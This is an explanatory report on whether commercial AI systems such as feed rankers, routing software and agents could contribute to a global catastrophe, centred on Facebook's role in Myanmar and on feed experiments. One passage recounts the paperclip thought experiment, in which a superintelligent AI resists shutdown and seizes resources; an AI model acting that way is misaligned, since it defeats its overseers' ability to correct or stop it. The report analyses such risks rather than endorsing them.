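# Could a consumer platform's or logistics company's AI cause a global catastrophe?

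## What counts as a global catastrophe, and what commercial AI systems do

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) for ordinary tasks such as recommending videos, planning parcel deliveries and answering customers who want refunds. Research on how AI might cause a catastrophe has mostly dealt with hypothetical machines that are as capable as people, or far more so. A bad film recommendation or a late parcel rarely kills anyone, so any account of how commercial AI could contribute to millions of deaths has to explain the steps in between. It also has to define how much harm counts as a global catastrophe.

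### The threshold

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, give a definition that later writers still cite. A disaster that kills 10 million people or causes 10 trillion dollars of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, counts as a global catastrophe, even if some region of the world escapes. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or causes 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, does not. Bostrom and Cirkovic deliberately leave the threshold between these figures vague. Because either deaths or damage can be enough, an economic collapse could qualify on financial losses alone.

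This is a very high threshold for a company. An accident that cost one firm a billion dollars would be major news, but reaching the upper figure of $10 trillion would take ten thousand of them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. The Global Challenges Foundation, according to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), sets it at a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today. Legislators have also set their own thresholds. The threshold of 10 million deaths falls between Chin's and the foundation's, and it comes with examples of events that do and don't meet it.

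Global catastrophes include far more than extinction. Bostrom and Cirkovic grade a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects them) and its probability. Existential risks, which threaten to end intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects, are a small, especially severe subset. Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, but it has recovered from many other global catastrophes. Bostrom and Cirkovic's historical examples include the Black Death, the two world wars, the Taiping Rebellion of 1851–1864 and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

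Most of the entries on that list took years, and few had a single decisive moment, so a slow process involving commercial AI can count. Much of the literature on AI is about existential risk, which is a stricter test. A chain of events that stops well short of extinction may still cause more than 10 million deaths.

### What the software does

A **recommender system** chooses and orders what each user sees, such as the next clip in a video app. A typical one gathers a few hundred candidates, predicts what the user will do with each, and turns those predictions into a score. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 10. A post with a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and ranks higher because the company weights comments so heavily. The score doesn't account for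 whether a post is true or what its readers do afterward.

A **routing system** assigns deliveries to vehicles or couriers and orders their stops. A parcel firm might use one to plan a van's round. Ten stops can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways and twenty in more than two quintillion, so the software can't try them all and searches for a good order instead of a perfect one. It takes into account distance, delivery time windows and the room left in the van.

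Both of these are narrow systems, which engineers wrote or trained for one kind of decision. A **general-purpose model** can do many kinds of tasks, including some its maker never planned for. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the *International AI safety report 2025* gives writing, coding, translating and making images as examples. A chatbot that drafts a letter to a landlord and then fixes a spreadsheet formula runs on a general-purpose model.

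An **agent** is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent asked to arrange a weekend away searches for trains, compares hotels, fills in the forms and pays with a stored card. It may make the payment without any human involvement. Agents often run a general-purpose model in a loop. The model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action.

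One company can run all four kinds of system. A delivery company needs to plan routes, probably ranks restaurants in its app, and may well train a general-purpose model and give it tools. Assessing the risk from "a delivery company's AI" therefore requires specifying which system is meant.

### Four routes to a catastrophe

A commercial system could cause the harm directly. It could fail, and other things could fail with it. It could also make a separate disaster more likely, or its small harms could add up with those of many other systems.

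**Direct harm** is the route with the longest literature. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls its most extreme form "decisive", meaning an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or irreversible decline. The best-known illustration is a thought experiment about manufacturing that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in 2003. Someone gives a superintelligent machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It resists being switched off, because that would stop it making paperclips, and it takes over whatever material it can reach, including human bodies. The argument behind the story combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, however trivial. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as self-preservation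 and gathering resources.

The danger in that story comes almost entirely from the AI's superintelligence, not from the stationery business. A narrow system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way, because a ranking program only produces an ordered list, and a list of videos can't launch a missile. A general-purpose model with tools could in principle, depending on what it can do and which accounts and machines it controls. People can also use a model to cause harm deliberately. Chin outlines the weapons version in three steps: a model has the relevant chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capability, an agent of that kind is released, and mass injury and death follow. None of these steps involves the business of the firm that trained the model, though whether it still affects the risk is disputed.

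**Shared failure** occurs when many users depend on one component and all stop when it stops. It requires neither intent nor great intelligence. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, in which minor faults in a complex and tightly coupled system can combine in ways nobody foresaw, even where each part seems to work as intended. Chin's example is a highly optimised supply chain in which a small disruption sets off feedback that makes the whole chain collapse.

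That example is hypothetical, and it leaves out how long the outage lasts. Shops keep some food, hospitals keep some drugs, and some generators have fuel. An outage that ends before these stocks run out costs money, perhaps a lot. To approach 10 million deaths, a failure would have to cut off things people cannot live without, in many countries at once, and continue after stocks ran out despite efforts to repair it.

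A **risk factor** makes a catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without itself causing one. The stock example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's future by itself but could push the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or to build something worse. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) take the term from the philosopher Toby Ord and argue that AI well short of human-level intelligence can also be a risk factor, through its effects on information and on who holds power over whom. One of their cases is from 2021, when Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. They use the case to illustrate how a state may struggle to govern firms that its own public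 relies on.

The size of a risk factor is easy to write down. If F is the factor and C the catastrophe, then the risk that F adds is

P(F) × [P(C given F) − P(C without F)]

provided that F really is what makes the difference. Say that a feed already exists, so that P(F) is 1, and that it raises the chance of a war with 10 million dead from 1.0% to 1.1% over a decade. These figures are invented too. The feed then adds one chance in a thousand, or 10,000 deaths in expectation, and in most possible histories there is no war and nothing to see. This is the trouble with the whole route. The contribution could be large and there might never be a body of evidence that showed it. It could also be zero, or negative: Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that AI may help people deal with existential risks as well, and they make no attempt to work out the balance. Theirs is a position paper, and what it establishes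 is that such causal paths are plausible.

Kasirzadeh contrasts a single decisive event with **accumulation**, in which many smaller disruptions wear down institutions, markets and trust. Each disruption is serious where it happens, but none is catastrophic on its own. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed sets off cascading failures. The disruptions come from AI's familiar social harms, including manipulation, false information, leaks of personal data, discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. A feed or a shopping assistant would be one contributor among thousands, so investigators might not be able to blame any single system.

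Ord would not call this an existential catastrophe, since he reserves the word for a single decisive event and excludes combinations of events that are bad in sum. That restriction matters less for a threshold of 10 million deaths, since many past catastrophes were drawn out. A more serious difficulty is that the hypothesis depends on critical thresholds past which a society can no longer recover, and Kasirzadeh leaves others to evaluate them. Until they are evaluated, it is hard to say what observation would count against the hypothesis. It also overlaps with the risk-factor route, though the two can be roughly separated by what causes the deaths. With a risk factor, the cause is a war or pandemic that could have happened anyway, whereas with accumulation it is a breakdown that the AI systems together produced, even if an outside shock triggers it.

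These routes overlap with the more common categories of AI risk, which are based on what went wrong. The same Australian department's summary of the *International AI safety report 2026* lists malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen similarly divide risks into misuse, accident and structural risk, where "structural" refers to how a system changes the world around it. Either a malfunction or a hacker can do direct harm or start a shared failure.

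### Critical systems, spread and failed defences

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) provides the most useful tool for checking whether any of these routes goes all the way to a catastrophe. The researchers, who were thinking mostly about asteroids, volcanoes and plagues, break every scenario into three components.

The first is a critical system, meaning any system whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The 2024 reprint of *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* lists seven groups of them: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole organism, ecological and sociotechnological. Commercial software mainly affects survival through the sociotechnological group, which includes the food supply, health care and utilities. A routing program, for example, might affect the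 food supply.

The second component is a mechanism of global spread. A regional crop failure falls far short of a global catastrophe because nothing carries it to the rest of the world. Avin and colleagues sort these mechanisms into natural forces of global scale, networks that people have built, and replicators, which copy themselves. Harm spreads fastest when mechanisms combine, as when a germ travels through airports, or a computer worm travels through the internet and can shut down health systems, mines and power plants. Avin and colleagues also include ideas that spread because they prompt people to share them, and they mention viral videos, so their framework covers recommender systems even though it wasn't designed for them.

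The third is a failure to prevent or limit the damage. It can happen at the level of individuals, relations between people, or institutions, or beyond any one institution. Avin and colleagues give the Fukushima nuclear accident as a local example, because the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

An asteroid strike shows how the three fit together. Nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid (failed prevention), the impact throws up dust that circles the planet (spread), and the dust blocks sunlight long enough to ruin the food supply (critical system). A super-eruption or a nuclear war could also ruin the food supply by blocking sunlight, although the causes are different. Avin and colleagues conclude that a way to grow food without sunlight would help against all three disasters.

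The classification contains no probabilities, so a scenario that fits all three components may still be very unlikely. Avin and colleagues tabulate eight scenarios by critical system and spread mechanism but omit prevention failures, because including them would split each scenario into many narrower ones. The classification also has to cover hazards such as asteroids, so it leaves out capabilities and access to other systems, which are the first things to find out about software.

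### Six questions for a commercial system

With that addition, the classification turns into six questions that one can put to any company's AI.

1. **What can it do?** A system that only sorts a list can reach a critical system only through the people who read the list. One that writes and runs code has other ways in.
2. **What does it have access to?** This covers accounts, data, machines, money and networks. Ability without access stays on the server.
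3. **How many people, firms or devices depend on it?** This is the difference between the regional crop failure and the global one.
4. **How do its failures spread?** They may pass through a shared component, through copies of the same software, through other companies' systems, or from person to person.
5. **How fast?** Avin and colleagues point out that ordinary disaster response, which leans on recovery and compensation, is inadequate where there is little time to react and no second chance.
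6. **Can people stop it or replace it?** Someone has to notice, have the authority to act, and have something else to use afterwards.

The six questions can be applied to a small pizza chain's routing program. The program can put delivery stops in order. It has access to customers' addresses and drivers' phones, and a few thousand people use it. If it breaks, pizzas arrive cold that evening, but the failure doesn't spread to anyone else, and the manager can plan routes with a map. If the chain handed its ordering, payments and supplier accounts to an agent running on a general-purpose model, and half the restaurants in the country rented the same agent, all six answers would change even though the business was the same. The agent would still be very far from causing 10 million deaths.

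Past accidents can answer some of these questions well, especially those about reach and speed, but they are a poor guide to harms that have never happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They suggest that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probabilities and losses. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A 2024 federal exercise had them estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with the street corner and wind direction specified. Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups kept independent. This makes sense because a vivid story can make an event feel likely even when the story is only coherent.

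## Facebook's feed and the violence in Myanmar

Facebook's feed in Myanmar is the commercial recommender system that investigators have come closest to blaming for mass killing. In 2017 the Myanmar army killed thousands of Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in the west of the country, and drove hundreds of thousands more into Bangladesh. People had been using Facebook for years to spread hatred of the Rohingya, and its ranking software may well have shown those posts to more people. But the army also ran propaganda on Facebook, and moderation in Burmese was poor, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking was to blame.

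### Myanmar in 2016 and 2017

Myanmar came online fast. Around 2010 only 1% of the population had phones, according to GZERO Media's *Digital Incitement*. By 2018 an estimated 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). Two Rohingya women who lost their homes later sued Facebook's owner, now called Meta. According to their complaint, as summarised in the US appeals court ruling *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Ninth Circuit, 2026), Facebook reached Myanmar in 2011 and Meta arranged with phone companies to install it on handsets before they went on sale.

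The UN investigator Yanghee Lee told the Human Rights Council in 2018 that "everything is done through Facebook in Myanmar." She added that ultra-nationalist Buddhists were using it to incite violence against the Rohingya, as reported in Vice's *Facebook Posts ‘Substantively Contributed’ to Myanmar Genocide, UN Investigators Say*.

The hatred in Myanmar was much older than Facebook. UN investigators traced decades of discrimination and abuse. They found that both the army and private groups spread hate speech, and that the civilian government failed to deal with it. *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, covers that history and the UN's findings on Facebook.

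In late 2016, an army operation drove tens of thousands of Rohingya across the border. In August 2017, a Rohingya armed group attacked 30 police posts and a military base. UN investigators called the army's response "grossly disproportionate to actual security threats", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.N. Calls for Myanmar Generals to Be Tried for Genocide*. Euronews (2018) reported that the investigators compiled hundreds of accounts of crimes including gang rape, the killing of children and the burning of hundreds of villages.

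Estimates of the death toll range from 10,000 to more than 25,000. Marzuki Darusman, chairman of the UN fact-finding mission, gave the low figure as a minimum in a speech (UN Geneva, 2018). Aid agencies and medical charities put deaths during the army's operation at nearly 14,000, according to TRT World's *UN investigators cite Facebook role in Rohingya crisis*. The high figure appears in 2022 news coverage by Cameron and DeGeurin, *Meta’s Toxic Algorithm ‘Substantially Contributed’ to Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar*. It counts deaths since 2017, so the longer period may explain some of the gap. Estimates of displacement vary less, with most between 700,000 and 750,000 people.

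### How engagement ranking works

Engagement ranking uses the scoring method already described for recommender systems. For each post from a friend, group or page, the software estimates the chance of each possible reaction, mostly from what the user and similar users did before. It multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest scores first. It also records each new reaction and uses it to update later estimates.

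A like is still worth 1 point and a comment 10, and a share is worth 20. These weights and the chances in the table are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the market will open late | 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40 |
| False rumour that Rohingya are planning an attack | 8% | 4% | 3% | 0.08 + 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.08 |

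The rumour scores 2.7 times as high as the notice, although fewer than half as many readers like it. A comment calling the rumour a lie adds the same 10 points to its score as a comment calling for revenge. If the company set all three weights to 1, the notice would rank above the rumour, with a score of 0.215 against 0.15. A company can therefore change how highly hostile posts rank without writing any rule about ethnic groups, and without intending to.

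Sharing adds to the effect. Suppose the rumour, ranked first, reaches 1,000 people, the notice below it reaches 300, and each share shows the post to 100 more. The rumour gets 30 shares and 3,000 new viewers, while the notice gets one or two shares and about 150 new viewers, a ratio of 20 to 1. If the feed had no ranking and each post reached 1,000 people, the ratio would still be 6 to 1, because readers are six times as likely to share the rumour. In this example, ranking more than triples the gap that readers' sharing habits would produce on their own.

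The complaint in the American case also alleges that the feed changed what people wrote. The Ninth Circuit judges illustrate this with a user who posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and then writes about supposed Rohingya plots against Buddhists. The second post gets more comments and shares, so the feed shows it to more people, who also react to it. The user notices the attention and starts writing more posts about plots and fewer recipes.

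It is uncertain how closely Facebook's actual ranking in 2017 matched this sketch. The complaint concerns a system Facebook introduced in 2009, which prioritised posts with high engagement scores and buried or left out the rest. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta adjusted its algorithms to favour negative posts because these kept people on the site, where they saw more advertisements. The judges disagreed about whether the system was tailored to individual users. Judge Ryan Nelson thought it was not, while Judge Marsha Berzon pointed to passages in the complaint alleging that it was.

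### What the UN, BSR and Amnesty found

The UN mission had much stronger evidence about the atrocities than about Facebook's feed. Its mandate covered three of Myanmar's states from 2011 onward. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018), the investigators named the army's commander-in-chief and five other generals as the main alleged perpetrators. They discussed Facebook only briefly, calling the role of social media "significant" and describing Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate.

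Darusman had gone further a few months earlier, telling reporters that social media had played a "determining role". The mission's written findings don't support a word that strong. Its members asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real-world discrimination and violence, which suggests they didn't consider the question settled.

Facebook commissioned its own assessment from the non-profit consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which carried it out between May and September 2018. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) discloses that Facebook paid for the work but BSR kept control of the text. BSR concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people using its platform to stir up division and incite violence offline.

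That admission is about prevention and gives little evidence on whether the product itself promoted the posts. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), the consultants' summary of their work, emphasises that most people were still learning to judge what they read online, the rule of law was weak, and a minority of users wanted to incite violence. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) calls the assessment "anodyne" and disputes the press's treatment of it as a confession.

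In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International concludes that Meta's ranking algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence against the Rohingya, and that this substantially increased the risk of mass violence. It also concludes that Meta "substantially contributed" to the abuses the Rohingya suffered.

Amnesty International drew partly on the Facebook Papers, internal company documents that a former employee leaked, and it also quotes Rohingya refugees. The documents help show what staff knew about the ranking, and the refugees can describe what they saw and what happened to them. Neither kind of evidence shows what people in Myanmar would have read or done under a different ranking. As human rights lawyers use the term, a company can "contribute" to an abuse that would have happened without it. Amnesty could therefore be right about Meta's responsibility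 even if the ranking had little effect on the number of deaths.

### Ranking, moderation and the army

Three things that people blame on "Facebook" need separating, because each has a different remedy and rests on different evidence.

The army's own campaign has the clearest link to the deaths. A commentary republished by Transcend cites an October 2018 *New York Times* report that the military had used Facebook for years to spread hate propaganda, false news and inflammatory posts. Soldiers also carried out the attacks, sometimes together with civilians. Without an army prepared to burn villages, the posts might have led to riots and lynchings, but they seem unlikely to have emptied a region within months.

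Facebook came close to admitting that its moderation failed when it accepted BSR's general conclusion that it had done too little. The plaintiffs allege that Facebook had no Burmese interface or terms of use, that users had to report dangerous Burmese posts through a tool that worked only in English, and that the company lacked enough competent moderators for the country. This failure would have mattered however Facebook ranked posts, even in a chronological feed, because a post that nobody removes can still spread through shares.

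Ranking is the hardest of the three to assess. The mechanism is plausible, and Facebook had an incentive to favour posts that held attention. But measuring the effect would require comparing what people in Myanmar saw with what they would have seen under another ranking, then connecting the difference to what they did. Researchers elsewhere have changed people's feeds at random to isolate such effects, but no such experiment on Myanmar in 2017 has come to light.

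Even perfect data wouldn't divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%, because the causes multiply each other's effects. In a hypothetical case, the army's posts would have reached 100,000 people in an unranked feed, ranking raised this to 300,000, and competent moderators could have cut it back to 100,000. Removing the ranking or improving moderation would each have reduced the audience by two thirds, and stopping the army from posting would have eliminated it. Those reductions add up to 233%. Each party could truthfully claim that fixing another party's failure would have prevented most of the exposure.

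There are also many steps between people seeing a post and someone being killed. Facebook could have affected the killing by drawing civilians into it, by building public support for the campaign, or by convincing officials that they would face no protest. It could also have had little influence on generals who had already decided what to do. The evidence suggests that the ranking probably made the violence more likely or worse, but doesn't show by how much.

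More data may exist. Facebook (2018) said in a later update to its post about the BSR assessment that it had preserved data in 2018 and had begun giving some to the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar. That body collects evidence for accountability efforts, so it is more likely to help establish who incited a particular crime than to estimate the ranking's effect across the country.

### Meta's replies and the lawsuits

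Facebook's public response in 2018 was contrite but limited. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) wrote, "We agree that we can and should do more," and said the company had invested heavily in staff, technology and partnerships that year. Amnesty International regards this as a partial acknowledgement, and complained in 2022 that Meta had still provided no effective remedy to Rohingya communities.

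Meta conceded far less in court. The two Rohingya women sued in California in 2021 on behalf of a proposed class of victims, asking for at least $150 billion. Meta argued that they had sued too late, that their claims failed on the merits, and that it was protected by Section 230, a 1996 US law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post there.

A district judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. The judges held that, under the court's earlier decisions, matching users with posts is a publisher's work, so Section 230 covers it even when an algorithm does the matching. They also found no plausible allegation that the algorithm treated posts against the Rohingya differently from other posts.

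The decision doesn't settle what Facebook's feed did. The judges were ruling on a motion to dismiss, so they worked from the complaint and heard no evidence. They treated the argument about the English-only reporting tool as abandoned because the plaintiffs' lawyers mentioned it only once in their opening brief and didn't defend it when Meta raised Section 230.

All three judges nevertheless wanted the full court to reconsider the scope of Section 230. Berzon and Judge William Fletcher would exclude recommendations from its protection. Nelson would exclude modern personalised algorithms, which he contrasted with the older one at issue in Myanmar, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the law professor Goldman (2026) objects that the judges could have decided the appeal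 on the deadline alone. He adds that they asked both sides for extra arguments about Section 230 and then criticised the law they had chosen to apply.

The plaintiffs petitioned for a rehearing by the full court, and Meta opposed the petition in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). A law firm's note from the autumn, Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?*, treats the question as still open and describes a split between American appeals courts. The Third Circuit allowed a claim over TikTok's recommendations to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting a "challenge" that encouraged viewers to choke themselves. The Fourth Circuit sided with Meta in a case about a mass shooter. The Supreme Court may eventually have to resolve the split.

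A separate court case in Kenya concerns the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region between 2020 and 2022. In autumn 2021, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in Bahir Dar, as a Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the government. Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him and urged readers to act quickly. According to Gathimba (2026), *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead on 3 November, three weeks after the first post. His son says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and the company did nothing, according to Antena 3's *Meta plătește 18 miliarde de dolari în SUA*.

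The son, Abrham Meareg, sued in December 2022 together with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty legal adviser who had also faced false accusations on Facebook, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation. They allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful posts. Meta replied that it isn't registered in Kenya and that its terms of service send such disputes to American courts, where Section 230 would probably have protected it. The High Court held that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because moderators had been reviewing Facebook posts in Nairobi for an outsourcing firm when the plaintiffs filed the case.

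The court let the case proceed on 3 April 2025 and has not yet decided whether the allegations are true, according to Mereja Media's *Meta returns to Kenya's High Court on Thursday*. The court scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026 on the petitioners' request to add new evidence, which Meta opposes.

The Ethiopian case, unlike the Myanmar case, involves specific posts and a named victim who was harmed three weeks later. A judge with access to Meta's records might be able to find out how many people saw those posts because of the ranking. In an opinion piece, Gathimba argues that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing inciting posts because removals would hurt its measure of "meaningful social interactions". Facebook built its ranking around that measure from 2018, after most of the Rohingya had fled, so even damning evidence about the later system would only partly apply to Myanmar.

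### How far this was from a global catastrophe

Estimates of the deaths from the violence in Myanmar range from 10,000 to 25,000, which is 0.1% to 0.25% of the 10 million deaths this report uses as the threshold for a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic say a disaster with 10,000 deaths is clearly not a global catastrophe. The $150 billion that the Rohingya plaintiffs asked for is 1.5% of the report's $10 trillion threshold.

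If violence on this scale broke out in all 193 UN member states, it would kill between 1.9 million and 4.8 million people, still short of 10 million. In Myanmar alone, 10 million deaths would have been a fifth of the population. For the toll to get that high, a feed would have to contribute to far deadlier conflicts, or to conflicts that set each other off.

The harm stayed inside one country because it depended on local conditions, namely an old persecution, an army willing to act on it, and a company that could barely moderate the language. Those conditions vary from country to country, and a rumour in Burmese has few readers abroad. Facebook itself was already operating across much of the world, and the Ninth Circuit judges remarked that its algorithm might have been the same everywhere. Refugees crossed the border in enormous numbers and put a heavy burden on Bangladesh, but the killing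 did not spread there.

For the killing to spread as well, other governments would have had to join in. Neighbouring states might have sent troops, or propagandists might have run similar campaigns in several languages at once, in countries whose armies were also ready to attack. The most dangerous case would be a war between large or nuclear-armed states, where a feed would matter if it made the public demand escalation or made leaders afraid to back down. Myanmar is a poor test of that possibility because its generals needed much less public support than a government entering a major war would. They controlled their own forces and were attacking a minority that had almost no means of fighting back.

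## Experiments on recommendation feeds and the claim that they raise other risks

Several teams have run experiments in the United States that randomly assign volunteers to different versions of a feed, though no researcher did this in Myanmar before the violence. The groups are otherwise alike, so a later difference between them should come from the feed. The measured effects on political attitudes range from none to small. Some writers nevertheless argue that feeds make pandemics, wars and other disasters more likely or harder to handle, but that argument depends on several further steps that none of these experiments tested.

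Most of the experiments measure **affective polarisation**, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60 points.

### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

Academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. Guess and colleagues gave one group a chronological feed instead of the ranked one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023), and in a separate experiment they removed reshared posts. In an experiment with 23,377 users, Nyhan and colleagues cut what one group saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third (*Like-minded sources on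 Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). People's feeds changed a good deal, but surveys found no measurable change in polarisation. A later review, *Opinion dynamics* (2025), lists the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources among those that did not reduce polarisation as expected.

A flaw in these studies, which Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024, is that Meta was running emergency measures against misinformation around the election at the time. The ordinary feed that the researchers used for comparison may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual.

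Later teams found ways to work without a platform's permission. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the software moved these posts up for some participants and down for others, without deleting any. According to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, people who saw more of the hostile posts felt about 2 points cooler towards the other party, and people who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer.

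That is a small change, but ranking alone produced it within ten days. The experiment doesn't show what X's own ranking does, because the researchers supplied the ranking.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the real thing. For about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. About a quarter of them, 1,206 people, had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Within that group, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative opinions than those who stayed put:

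| Outcome after switching the algorithm on | Difference |
|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 percentage points |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points |

Neither party loyalty nor affective polarisation changed. More surprisingly, people who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change in opinion in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. It showed posts from political activists about 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. Users who switched it on started following conservative activists, whose posts would still have been in their feeds after they switched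 it off. The researchers can't rule out another explanation, that people who had chosen a chronological feed differ from everyone else in some way the survey missed.

The longest of these experiments ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and tested five alternative rankings on them. One ranking moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage. A third added news from credible outlets with a range of political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

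On average, the five rankings reduced the polarisation index by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a person in the middle of the population past about 1% of other people. The gap in warmth between the parties narrowed by 1.5 points. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other side or on support for partisan violence.

The result on polarisation is fragile. Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the software answered the final survey. The researchers also tested ten main outcomes, and even if the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. Three of the ten results were significant, so luck probably doesn't explain all of them, though it could explain the one on polarisation. The better reason to believe the polarisation result is that Piccardi and colleagues had already found an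 effect of similar size by a similar method.

### Months, years and violence

Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, according to Stray and colleagues. If feeds caused all of the recent rise, and it built up steadily, their effect would be 0.15 points in a three-month experiment and 0.08 in a seven-week one. The six-month experiment only just detected an effect of 1.5 points. None of these studies could therefore have confirmed the critics' worst suspicion, that feeds caused the entire recent rise, even if it were true.

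The null result for X also need not contradict the finding that alternative rankings lowered polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues describe the null result as precisely estimated, and their published estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to +0.03 standard deviations. That interval includes +0.027, so X's algorithm might raise polarisation by as much as the alternative rankings lowered it.

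Switching off an algorithmic feed is also a poor way to measure its earlier effects. If the algorithm leads a user to follow fifty angry accounts, a chronological feed will still show posts from those accounts, only in a different order. In a 2018 experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite, people who took the more drastic step of deactivating Facebook became less polarised. In its account of the X experiment, the University of St.Gallen suggests that party loyalty might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

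The experiments are also limited because each team changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. Politicians, journalists and full-time posters kept writing for the usual ranking. If a company changed the ranking for all its users, these people might write differently, and their readers would see different posts whatever feed they had chosen. Stray and colleagues expect this would increase the benefits of a better ranking, but their experiment couldn't measure it.

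Timing may matter too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed in many different months. The switch raised engagement in about a third of them. The simulation covers engagement, not attitudes, but it gives reason not to read much into results from any single period. It is even harder to generalize from American volunteers, in a country with two entrenched parties, to a country where an army is preparing to attack a minority.

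None of this is evidence that the long-run effect is large. People can adapt to a feed or get bored with it, in which case results from a few weeks would overstate the long-run harm.

An effect on attitudes, such as feeling 2 points cooler towards Republicans, also does not establish an effect on violence. Stray and colleagues asked people how far they thought violence by their own party was justified, and whether it was ever acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders. Their answers are more relevant to violence than warmth scores are, but they are still survey answers. Stray and colleagues also acknowledge that political scientists disagree about whether affective polarisation leads people to support political violence, and that some find little evidence that it does.

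Averages can hide a rare effect that matters. If a feed left almost everyone unchanged but pushed one user in 100,000 into taking part in an attack, a study of 9,386 people would most likely include no such user. In a country with 20 million users, as Myanmar had in 2018, there would be 200. An experiment on ordinary volunteers can't rule out such an effect, and it would be unethical to run one that could.

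### How a recommender can gain by changing its users

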